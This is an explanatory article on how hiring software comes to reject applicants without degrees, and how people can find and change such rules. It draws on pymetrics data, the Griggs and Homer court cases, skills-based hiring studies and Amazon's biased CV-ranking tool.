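# How people find and change the criteria of automated hiring filters: the example of a degree requirement

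## How a screening model comes to reject people without degrees

A screening model is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before an interview. Employers use these models mainly because they get more applications than their staff can read. Some models apply requirements that a person typed in, and a university degree is a common one. Others take their criteria from records of earlier hiring, and they can end up rejecting everyone without a degree even though nobody at the company chose that rule. To correct such a rule, someone has to notice it, find a place to change it, and check that later applicants get a different result, so deleting a line from the job advert is not enough.

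### From application to rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that sold screening models to large employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The employer sent each applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for that position turned the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. The software then compared the score with a threshold, the score an applicant needed to go forward, which was 0.5 in this data. It labeled applicants above the threshold "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", and the employer decided whom to interview.

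On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cutoff and received a "do not recommend". This was formally only advice, but Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for a hiring manager to read. That is an assumption, since the records contain the recommendations but not the employers' final decisions. It is less safe where fewer people apply, since earlier research they cite found that employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

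*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) points out that the programs that score CVs are also central to sourcing, the stage before anyone applies, when employers build a pool of candidates. A preference for degrees may therefore affect who hears about a job at all.

### Written rules and learned rules

A written rule is a criterion that a person sets in advance. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, described a degree rule in WorkingNation's *AI powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent creating hidden workers*: "does this person have a college degree? No, exclude, yes, continue."

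*Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany and found that over 90% of the employers used recruiting software to filter or rank applicants. Most of these systems use a proxy, a feature that stands in for something harder to observe, and a degree is often the proxy for skill or work ethic. In the same survey, 88% of employers agreed that the process screens out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they do not match the exact criteria. This figure reflects employers' opinions rather than a count of lost candidates, but it is hard to dismiss because they were criticising their own filters.

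Someone with access to the settings can easily find a written rule and delete it. A learned rule is a criterion that a model picked up from past data, and it may not be stated anywhere. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) describes how this happens. Developers give the software examples with known answers, such as past applicants whom the company hired or rejected. The software adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples, then applies the same patterns to new people. It finds correlations but cannot distinguish which of them are causes. In the paper's hypothetical example, if the people who sneezed in a set of interview videos happened to perform better, a model trained on those videos would give extra points for sneezing.

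*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of one CV-screening model in which the two features it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. No employer would list either as a requirement. A model could much more easily learn to favour a degree, because so many employers have openly selected for one.

A model can also learn a written rule from past hiring decisions. The large American company that Li and colleagues studied required a bachelor's degree for every position in their data. Suppose a company like that trains a model on its past hires and rejections, and later drops the requirement from its adverts. This doesn't change the model, which was trained on records where everyone hired had a degree.

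Leaving the degree out of the data may not help either, because other features can carry the same information. Costa and colleagues give the example of a home address. An employer that wants staff who live nearby might reasonably consider it, but an address is also a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A graduate internship or a certain kind of first job could likewise be a proxy for a degree.

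### An invented example

The following model is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. It scores each applicant like this:

Score = −3 + 2.5 × degree + 0.2 × years of experience + 0.5 × skills test

Degree is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for everyone else. Experience is measured in years, from 0 to 5, and the skills test is scored from 0 to 3 points. The employer invites everyone whose model score is 0 or above.

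The best possible applicant without a degree has five years of experience and full marks on the test. This applicant scores −3 + 0 + 1 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the model rejects them and every other applicant without a degree, even though the formula has no explicit rule to reject non-graduates. The same applicant with a degree scores 2.0. A graduate with no experience and one point out of three on the test scores exactly 0 and gets an invitation.

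A weight of 2.5 for a degree could come from recruiters' past decisions. Many scoring models are logistic regressions, in which the score is the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance, which matches the 0.5 threshold in the pymetrics data. Suppose the company's old records cover many applicants with two years of experience and one point on the test, and recruiters invited 60 of every 100 graduates in this group and 11 of every 100 non-graduates. The odds of an invitation were 60 to 40, or 1.5, for graduates and 11 to 89, or about 0.12, for non-graduates. The graduates' odds were roughly twelve times the non-graduates' odds, and the natural logarithm of twelve is about 2.5, so a model fitted to records with this pattern gives a degree that weight.

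The recruiters in this example invited only 11 in 100 applicants without degrees, and the model invites none. It estimates such an applicant's chance of an invitation quite accurately, at 11%, but it rejects everyone whose estimated chance is below 50%. Even the best applicant without a degree gets only 38%, while an otherwise identical graduate gets 88%. The model learns a preference for graduates from the training data, and the threshold turns that preference into a complete bar on people without degrees.

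### Why rejected applicants cannot prove the model wrong

An employer cannot observe whether the applicants its model rejected would have done the job well, because they never get the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") is known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), models trained on such data may perform well on the people whose results are visible and still fail on the full population. The employer in the invented example could follow its new staff for ten years and find that the model predicts their performance well, but all of them would be graduates. Retraining on the newer records would make the problem worse, because those records would no longer include the 11 in 100 non-graduates whom recruiters used to invite.

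The missing results distort a model in different ways depending on how earlier managers chose whom to hire. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed below average. If interview performance helps predict job performance, a model trained on the people he hired will underrate women.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a case with the opposite result. A biased manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, so the few who are hired are especially good. A model trained on the productivity of the manager's hires will predict higher productivity for Black applicants and select more of them than the manager did.

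The same could happen with degrees if non-graduates had to be exceptional for the company to hire them. This is a reason not to assume that biased records always produce an equally biased model. The result depends heavily on whether developers train the model to predict past decisions, which copies the old preference, or later job performance, which may undo it. But the reversal only works if the company hired at least some non-graduates, because otherwise the model has no data on how they perform in the job.

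One solution is to interview some people because the model's predictions about them are uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to the American company, whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the CV alone. Their ordinary model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. Their exploring model ranked applicants by the highest plausible estimate of that chance, so when two applicants had the same predicted chance, the one with the less certain prediction ranked higher. Both models then added the results of their choices to their training data.

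| Who chose the interviewees | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model was somewhat worse than the ordinary one at picking people who would be hired, but still far better than the recruiters. The comparison is a reconstruction from old records, so Li and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to people the company never interviewed. They did this in several ways, with similar results. They measured quality by whether someone would be hired under the company's own criteria, which may not have been good ones. Every position required a bachelor's degree, so the experiment could not test how exploring affects people without one. The same logic should apply to them, but the percentages may differ.

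### Reversing one result or changing the rule

A person can respond to a bad rejection with an override, which reverses the tool's result for one applicant, or with a criteria change, which alters the rule, model, instructions or threshold for everyone who applies afterwards. In the invented example, a recruiter who calls in the applicant who scored −0.5 is overriding the tool. The next applicant with the same record will also score −0.5, and the software will reject them too.

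A recruiter's override helps an applicant even less when several employers share a model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants at more than one company. If such a model rejects an applicant at one company, it will also reject them at another that uses it, and a recruiter who overrides the rejection at the first company can't change the result at the other.

The table lists the places where a person can act, with the effect in the invented example.

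| Where a person acts | What they do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One result | Invite a rejected applicant | That person gets an interview; the rule stays |
| The threshold | Lower it from 0 to −0.5 | Every graduate passes, even with no experience and no test points; a non-graduate still needs full marks on everything |
| The inputs | Remove the degree field and change nothing else | The best possible score is −0.5, so the model rejects everybody |
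| The model | Edit the weights, or retrain on other data | The result depends on the new weights |
| The instructions | Rewrite what the tool should look for | This applies to tools that take instructions in words, which the invented model does not |
| The decision to use the tool | Switch it off | People have to read the applications |

Neither of the criteria changes in the threshold and input rows does what the person presumably wanted, though both sound like reasonable fixes. A change to the criteria can affect every later applicant and still leave the degree rule in place, so somebody has to check the results afterwards.

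### Who is in a position to act

The people who can override a result are often not the people who can change the criteria. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone can halt, modify or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, the people responsible review results in bulk and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when an officer orders a retraining.

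Their hiring example is a tool that scores recorded video interviews. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants produces a score from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can drag down their scores. The three layers look like this:

- A hiring manager handles real-time oversight. A warning tool monitors transcription errors and audio quality, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.
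- A technician handles systemic oversight, using a dashboard of fairness measures to watch for shifts in the scores of different groups. The technician can warn the others or stop the tool.
- Compliance officers decide whether reported problems really are fairness problems. They can also stop the tool, and suggest solutions.

Nobody on this list edits or retrains the model. The general framework allows for that, but in the example the most anyone can do is turn the model off, and whoever built the tool would presumably have to fix it. The example is an illustration the researchers wrote to try out their own template, so it cannot show that the arrangement works. Filling in the template did reveal a practical risk that two people formally in charge of oversight may each leave the problem to the other.

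A degree rule would be hard for a hiring manager to spot. The manager sees one rejected application from an experienced person with full marks and thinks the tool made an odd mistake. A technician who compared selection rates (the share of each group's applicants who go forward) would immediately see zero for non-graduates, but only if the dashboard separates people by education. It also has to separate them by job. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants. That gap is too small to raise concern under the usual US standard, which is a rate of at least four-fifths of the highest group's. When they examined each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell short of that standard by a statistically significant margin in about one in ten positions. The games did not openly ask about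 race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it produced.

A person can hold one of these roles without doing it well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU body that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, restates these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and describes cases in which they were missing.

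The first condition is that the person has the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the person can disregard its output and forward problems to the company that supplies it. This seems too weak for a learned degree rule, because any change beyond the individual case then depends on whether the supplier acts. The EDPS gives an example where outside advisers lacked the power to intervene. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

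Access to information means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it. A recruiter who sees only "−0.5, reject" lacks this access, but could work out the problem in a minute if the screen also showed the formula.

The EDPS uses "agency" for the condition that Sterz and colleagues call self-control, with a slightly different emphasis. Sterz and colleagues mean that the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. The EDPS is more concerned with whether the organisation lets the person act. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override its decisions, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

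Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they have to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues point to a conflict built into hiring, where an HR manager may have to both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. When the model's score defines who looks best, inviting someone without a degree feels like lowering the standard. Targets can also undermine these intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for supposedly overpaid benefits, the EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review because management wanted a high volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad or conflicting intentions, but that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

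## Qualification rules written by people: two court cases and the employers who dropped degrees

A written rule is easier to study than a learned one, because people can read it, challenge it in court and see what happens when an employer drops it. The supreme courts of the US and the UK have ruled on qualification rules, and researchers have tracked thousands of jobs from which employers removed a degree requirement.

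Neither US nor UK discrimination law protects people simply for lacking a degree. But a degree rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group, such as people of a particular race or age, at a disadvantage, even if the rule looks neutral and the employer meant no harm. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and UK lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

### A diploma rule at a power station

The US doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Fourteen of the station's 95 employees were Black, and thirteen of them brought the case. Until July 1965, Duke Power openly kept its Black workers in the Labor department. Only white people worked in the other four departments, where even the lowest-paid job paid more than the highest-paid job in Labor.

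In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma from new hires in every department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it required a diploma to transfer out of that department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (the US law against employment discrimination) took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires outside Labor.

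That September, Duke Power began letting existing staff without diplomas qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical understanding. It set the pass marks at about the national median for high-school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed. The tests were therefore a harder standard to meet than the diploma requirement.

According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court connected the difference to the inferior education Black people had received in segregated schools. The tests had a similar effect. In another case the Court cited, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two that Duke Power used.

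The lower courts had allowed the diploma rule because they found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But it ruled against the company because Title VII applies to the consequences of a requirement as well as the motive for it. If a requirement excludes far more Black applicants than white applicants, the employer has to show that it has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma rule had such a relationship. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the general quality of its workforce.

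The strongest evidence against the rule came from the company's own staff. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the rule still worked in the departments that now required a diploma, and they performed satisfactorily and won promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, people without diplomas made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of all white employees.

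This evidence existed only because Duke Power had once hired people without diplomas. An employer whose filter has always rejected non-graduates would have no similar evidence to show a court.

The Court left employers free to set demanding qualifications. It said that Congress had not told them to prefer less qualified people, and that tests are lawful if they "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

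### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court did not specify how large a gap between groups has to be before an employer must justify its rule. Federal agencies later adopted the four-fifths standard, under which they generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

Suppose 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B have degrees. The employer rejects everyone without a degree and sends every graduate forward, so the selection rates are also 60% and 30%. The ratio is 30 / 60 = 0.5, well below 0.8. The census figures in *Griggs* give an even lower ratio of 12 / 34, or about 0.35, although they describe men across the whole state, not the people who applied to Duke Power.

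The same arithmetic shows how little a few overrides achieve. Suppose recruiters rescue some of the rejected non-graduates, at the same rate in both groups:

| Share of non-graduates rescued | Group A's selection rate | Group B's selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 64% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 70% | 47.5% | 0.68 |
| 48% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 0.80 |

To reach 0.8, recruiters would have to reverse nearly half of all rejections. It would be simpler to replace the rule than to make that many exceptions.

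A rule with a ratio below 0.8 can still be lawful if the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, as HR-Guide's *EEO* explains, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would meet its legitimate needs without the same impact. In the invented example, the applicant might propose a skills test.

Under the federal guidelines, agencies could also overlook a disparity caused by screening software, because they usually looked at the results of the whole hiring process. They would ask an employer to examine one component only in certain circumstances, such as when courts had already found that kind of requirement unrelated to similar jobs. If later interviews favoured group B, the overall ratio could rise above 0.8 while the ratio at the degree filter stayed at 0.5.

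### US federal policy since April 2025

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The main agency for hiring is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Two years earlier, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had discussed how employers could assess AI selection tools for adverse impact.

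By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). That month it also voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforces, as the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports.

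Disparate impact is still part of US law because Congress wrote it into Title VII, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. Applicants can therefore still bring their own claims, as some are doing against Workday, a supplier of hiring software. But applicants rejected by a degree filter can no longer expect the federal government to take up their case, and a private claim costs money and requires evidence that the employer or its supplier usually holds.

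Losing the workforce reports probably matters less for finding a degree rule, because they counted the people a company employed and couldn't show whom its software had rejected. An employer can also still calculate the four-fifths ratio from its own records, though it has less reason to worry about the result.

### A law degree and an employee near retirement

The UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) concerned a promotion rule. Mr Homer left the police in 1995, aged 51, as a detective inspector and became a legal adviser at the Police National Legal Database, which provides legal advice to police forces. Applicants did not then need a law degree if they had exceptional experience in criminal law and a lesser legal qualification, and his employer accepted that he had both. It later made a degree essential for new recruits, but this did not affect him.

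The organisation had trouble attracting good candidates, so in 2005 it introduced a new career structure with three steps above the starting grade. The top step required a law degree, and Homer met all the other criteria. The business director supported his application, and later his internal appeal, but felt the rules obliged her to refuse him. She had the information and the right intentions that effective oversight requires, but she lacked the power, which is another of the four conditions described earlier.

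Homer was 62 by then and due to retire at 65. A part-time law degree would have taken him at least four years, so he could not have finished it before retiring.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal both decided that Homer's approaching retirement, rather than his age, had put him at a disadvantage, because anyone about to leave the job for any reason would have had the same problem. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, imagined an employer that requires its staff to have beards. On the lower courts' reasoning, the employer could say that women are disadvantaged by their inability to grow a beard rather than by their sex. Homer likewise lacked the time for a degree because he was near retirement, and he was near retirement because of his age.

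UK claimants do not need a four-fifths calculation, but they have to show that a rule puts their group at "a particular disadvantage" compared with other people. Lady Hale explained that this wording, which the Equality Act 2010 also uses, avoids the need for statistics where none might exist. This makes it easier to challenge a rule that affects very few people, as in Homer's case, where he seems to have been the only person in his position.

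The employer then has to justify the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which means it must be suited to the aim and reasonably necessary for it. The tribunal has to weigh the employer's real needs against the harm to the disadvantaged group, so it isn't enough that a reasonable employer might think the rule justified. Everyone accepted that recruiting and keeping good staff was a legitimate aim, but Lady Hale pointed out that recruiting staff and keeping them are two aims, and that a degree rule may serve one better than the other. A promise of promotion for people with law degrees could attract new graduates, but the appeal tribunal had been sceptical that it would help to keep experienced advisers without a law degree.

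Lady Hale said that making an exception for Homer might be good personnel management but could not answer a discrimination claim, because any exception has to cover everyone the rule adversely affects. She mentioned that the employer could have taken a broader approach, either by exempting staff who already worked there when it introduced the rule or by accepting other qualifications.

Lord Mance explained that an exception only for Homer, or only for people close to retirement, might discriminate against a younger colleague. If somebody with Homer's experience didn't need a law degree to do the work, an equally experienced colleague of 45 might not need one either. In the terms used for screening models, Homer had asked for an override, while the judges were discussing a criteria change.

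The Supreme Court sent the question of justification back to the employment tribunal, which decided that the employer had not justified the rule, according to Brightmine, an information service for HR departments. When the Supreme Court ruled in April 2012, Homer was more than three years past the normal retirement age.

### How employers apply their own rules

Most degree rules never reach a court, but *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, gives some idea of how employers were using them. Fuller and colleagues surveyed executives in January and February 2020. In May and June they surveyed more than 8,000 "hidden workers", people who want a job or more hours but whom employers' hiring processes overlook. The answers describe the hiring software of 2020, before employers could ask a language model to read a CV.

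Overall, 63% of employers had a recruitment management system (75% in the US, 58% in the UK and 54% in Germany). The figure of more than 90% who use the software to filter or rank applicants must therefore be a share of the employers who have it, not of all employers.

Among the business leaders, 78% estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of the candidates for middle-skill jobs. For these jobs, 94% agreed that the process screened out qualified people, an even higher share than for high-skill jobs. Degrees were only one of the criteria. Nearly half of employers filtered out middle-skill candidates who had been out of work for more than six months, whether because of an illness, a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting.

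Fuller and colleagues distinguish negative filters, which reject people for something they lack, from affirmative filters, which look for the skills the job needs. A degree requirement can work either way in principle, but a mandatory question that rejects anyone who answers "no" is clearly a negative filter.

The survey also suggests why old requirements persist. When employers advertised a middle-skill job, 72% reused the previous advert or changed it slightly, and only 8% wrote a new one. Employers add new requirements to the old ones, and a degree rule can stay in place for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

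Employers did not always follow their own requirements, though. Looking back over three years of hiring, 47% said that half or fewer of the people they had hired for middle-skill jobs met every requirement in the advert. It is therefore hard to tell from an advert alone whether an employer enforces a degree requirement automatically or treats it as a preference.

### What happened when employers dropped the requirement

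In the years before and after the pandemic, many large US employers announced that they would stop asking for degrees. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, checked whether these employers then hired different people. The study is a joint project of Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group.

They used job adverts to find about 11,300 roles from which a large employer had removed a degree requirement in 2014 or later. A role here means one occupation at one employer, such as web developers at a particular bank. They then used a database of the online career histories of 65 million US workers to compare the people hired into these roles before and after the change.

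The share of people hired into these roles who lacked a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

Only 3.6% of roles had dropped a requirement, so the effect on the whole labour market was tiny. US employers make about 77 million hires a year, and 77 million × 3.6% × 3.5% is about 97,000, or roughly one hire in 800. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the results from large firms apply to every employer and that employers hire for the changed roles at an average rate.

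The average also conceals large differences between employers:

| Group | Share of firms | Hiring after the change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | 18% more workers without degrees, on average | Walmart, Apple, General Motors |
| In name only | 45% | Little or no change | Bank of America, Amazon, Oracle |
| Backsliders | 18% | An early increase that later disappeared | Nike, Uber, Delta Air Lines |

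Some of the 45% of firms may have deleted the degree requirement from the advert and left the filter running. But the data cover only people who got jobs, so they can't show whether non-graduates applied, whether software rejected them, or whether a manager read their applications and preferred somebody else. Sigelman and colleagues mainly point to hiring managers, who compare candidates with each other and may still use a degree to choose between them.

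The in-name-only firms may also have had less room to improve, because they already hired somewhat more non-graduates before the change. Across all the roles, more than 40% of the people hired under the old adverts had no bachelor's degree. The requirement therefore cannot have been an absolute bar in most of these jobs, which fits what employers told Fuller and colleagues about ignoring their own criteria. Removing a rule that people already ignore will not change much. Removing it could have a much larger effect where software enforces it strictly, but the study did not separate those employers from the rest.

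*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a follow-up study of more than 1,000 large US employers, looked at certificates and other qualifications short of a degree. When firms dropped a degree requirement, the share of hires with such a credential rose by 2 percentage points. A person can hold both a certificate and a degree, so this figure doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier study's.

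Rao and colleagues also found no correlation between how often a firm asked for these credentials in its adverts and how often it hired people who had them. One explanation they offer is that most applicant-tracking software has a place to record a degree but no fields for a certificate's issuer, number or expiry date, so recruiters can't easily search for certificates. This seems plausible, but they did not test how much of the gap it explains. OneTen, which co-published the study, promotes hiring by skills and has an interest in the findings.

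Their report misquotes the 2024 result, stating that fewer than 4% of the changed adverts led an employer to hire a non-graduate. In fact, the share of non-graduates among those hired was already above 40% and rose by 3.5 percentage points.

Employers are still dropping degree requirements. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* reports a 2026 survey of 2,000 US employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation. In the previous three years, 23% had dropped the requirement for at least some jobs, and another 20% were in the process of doing so. Given the earlier results, these figures poorly predict how many non-graduates will get jobs.

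### Reasons to keep a degree rule

Some employers have to require a degree because state law makes one a condition of the licence for the job. Dropping the requirement would only attract applicants they can't legally hire. But these laws are not always good evidence that the work needs a degree. The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity's *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation* (2025) points out that several states require a bachelor's or master's degree for jobs that people in other states do with less education.

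Cost is the more common reason for screening by degree. A computer can check for a degree almost instantly, while assessing skills properly takes staff, tests and interviews. According to an article in Higher Ed Dive, "bachelor's degree" became a useful search term because it cut the pile of applications to a manageable size. Employers are more tempted to use this filter when more graduates are looking for work. ABC 17 News carried a report on this risk after the US government's layoffs in 2025, which put more people with degrees on the job market. But a filter that is cheap to run can still be costly if the employer then struggles to find anyone to hire.

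A newer argument is that AI-written applications may lead employers back to qualifications that are harder to fake, such as degrees, which take years to earn. A thoughtful cover letter used to show effort and writing ability, but it no longer does if anybody can produce one with AI in a few seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models a labour market in which employers can no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the hiring rate of high-ability workers falls by 14.9%, while low-ability workers who charge little get hired 13.8% more often.

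This supports the claim that employers lose something when letters become worthless, but it is weaker support for a degree rule. In the same model, the other characteristics employers could observe did not let the most able workers stand out, so an employer can't assume that an old signal will replace the lost one. A short supervised test would also be hard to fake and would not exclude anyone in advance.

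All of these arguments depend on how well a degree predicts future performance. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known summary in 1998, a review that combined 85 years of research on hiring methods. They reported a correlation of 0.10 between years of education and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. If both follow a bell curve, the more educated of two randomly chosen workers will perform better about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

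In the review, other methods had much higher figures, including 0.54 for work samples, where applicants do a piece of the actual job, and 0.51 for structured interviews, where everyone answers the same questions. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many such figures were too high and lowered these two to 0.33 and 0.42, which are still several times the figure for education.

The 0.10 figure may understate how useful education is across all applicants, because the selective labels problem applies here too. Years of schooling are also a crude measure. They treat a law degree and a history degree the same, though an employer hiring a legal adviser has good reason to care about the difference. The figure is a strong argument against a general degree requirement, but a weaker one against requiring specific training that the job uses.

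Evidence from the employers that changed their hiring is encouraging but limited. At the leading firms in the 2024 study, two-year retention among non-graduates in the changed roles was 10 percentage points higher than among their graduate colleagues. But retention does not measure how well people do the job, and some of these workers may have stayed because other employers were still filtering them out.

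## Amazon's CV-ranking tool and the methods for finding a learned rule

A learned rule has to be discovered before anyone can challenge it, unlike the written requirements that Duke Power's workers and Mr Homer took to court. In the best-known case, Amazon found that its experimental CV-ranking tool marked women down.

### What happened at Amazon

Reuters made the story public in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). From 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people at Amazon's Edinburgh engineering hub built software to find promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. They trained the models on ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men. Dastin doesn't say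 what outcome the models learned to predict, such as whom Amazon had hired, so it is unclear exactly how training on mostly men's CVs led the models to penalise women.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It gave lower ratings to CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to applicants from two women's colleges. It gave little weight to the programming skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

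Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the other terms it had identified. Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort people. These are hard to rule out because, although an engineer could test 50,000 terms one at a time, the terms form about 1.25 billion pairs, and a pair can reveal something that neither word reveals alone. Few people would have thought to put "executed" on a list of suspicious words. Someone trying to remove a degree rule would have the same trouble, because neutralising "BSc" and "university" leaves "dissertation" and "graduate scheme" untouched.

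Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. Bias was part of the reason, but the models also often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the results were almost random. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Because the company had little reason to keep repairing a tool that barely worked, the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that a biased model can't be repaired.

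Nearly all of this comes from five people familiar with the project, whom Dastin does not name. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems, but said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they looked. Both accounts could be true if Amazon doesn't count looking at a ranking as evaluating someone. Dastin doesn't say how many women the tool marked down, by how much, or how the company found the penalties.

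### Swap tests

A swap test scores the same application twice with one detail changed. To look for a degree rule, an overseer takes an application from someone without a degree, adds a degree to a copy, runs both versions through the tool and compares the scores. The overseer repeats this with many other applications. The idea comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers fictional CVs that differ only in one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends the same design for testing matching algorithms.

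The overseer must be able to submit test applications and see the scores, but doesn't need the model's code. Outsiders can send paired applications too, but they only learn who gets a reply. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such studies can't show what part an algorithm played in the decision.

In the invented example from earlier, adding a degree raises every non-graduate's score by 2.5 points. This turns a rejection into an invitation for most of them, but the model still rejects those with no points on the skills test and less than two and a half years of experience. An overseer who tested only these applicants and looked only at the final result would wrongly conclude that the degree made no difference, so it is better to record the scores as well.

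*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) shows how much the distance from the threshold matters. Barach's method scores each application as submitted, then again with details such as sex, race and age set to those of the advantaged group, and flags the decision if it changes. An earlier version ignored the threshold and measured how much of the score's explanation came from those details. Barach tested how reliably this earlier measure and the size of the score change each ranked changed decisions above unchanged ones. The earlier measure got 0.265 and the size of the score change got 0.963, where guessing would get 0.5.

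The figure is high partly because Barach defines a biased decision by the same re-scoring that the method uses. The tests also used public datasets about income and reoffending, not a deployed hiring tool. Barach counted education as a legitimate qualification in the income data, so the tests would not have flagged a degree rule. Someone looking for such a rule has to add the degree to the details that the test changes.

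Swap tests miss any proxy that the tester doesn't think to change. If a model relies on graduate internships, adding a degree to a CV without an internship may have no effect. Deleting a degree can create a three-year gap, which the model may penalise. A fairer comparison replaces the degree with a job or apprenticeship that covers the same dates and takes up the same space on the CV.

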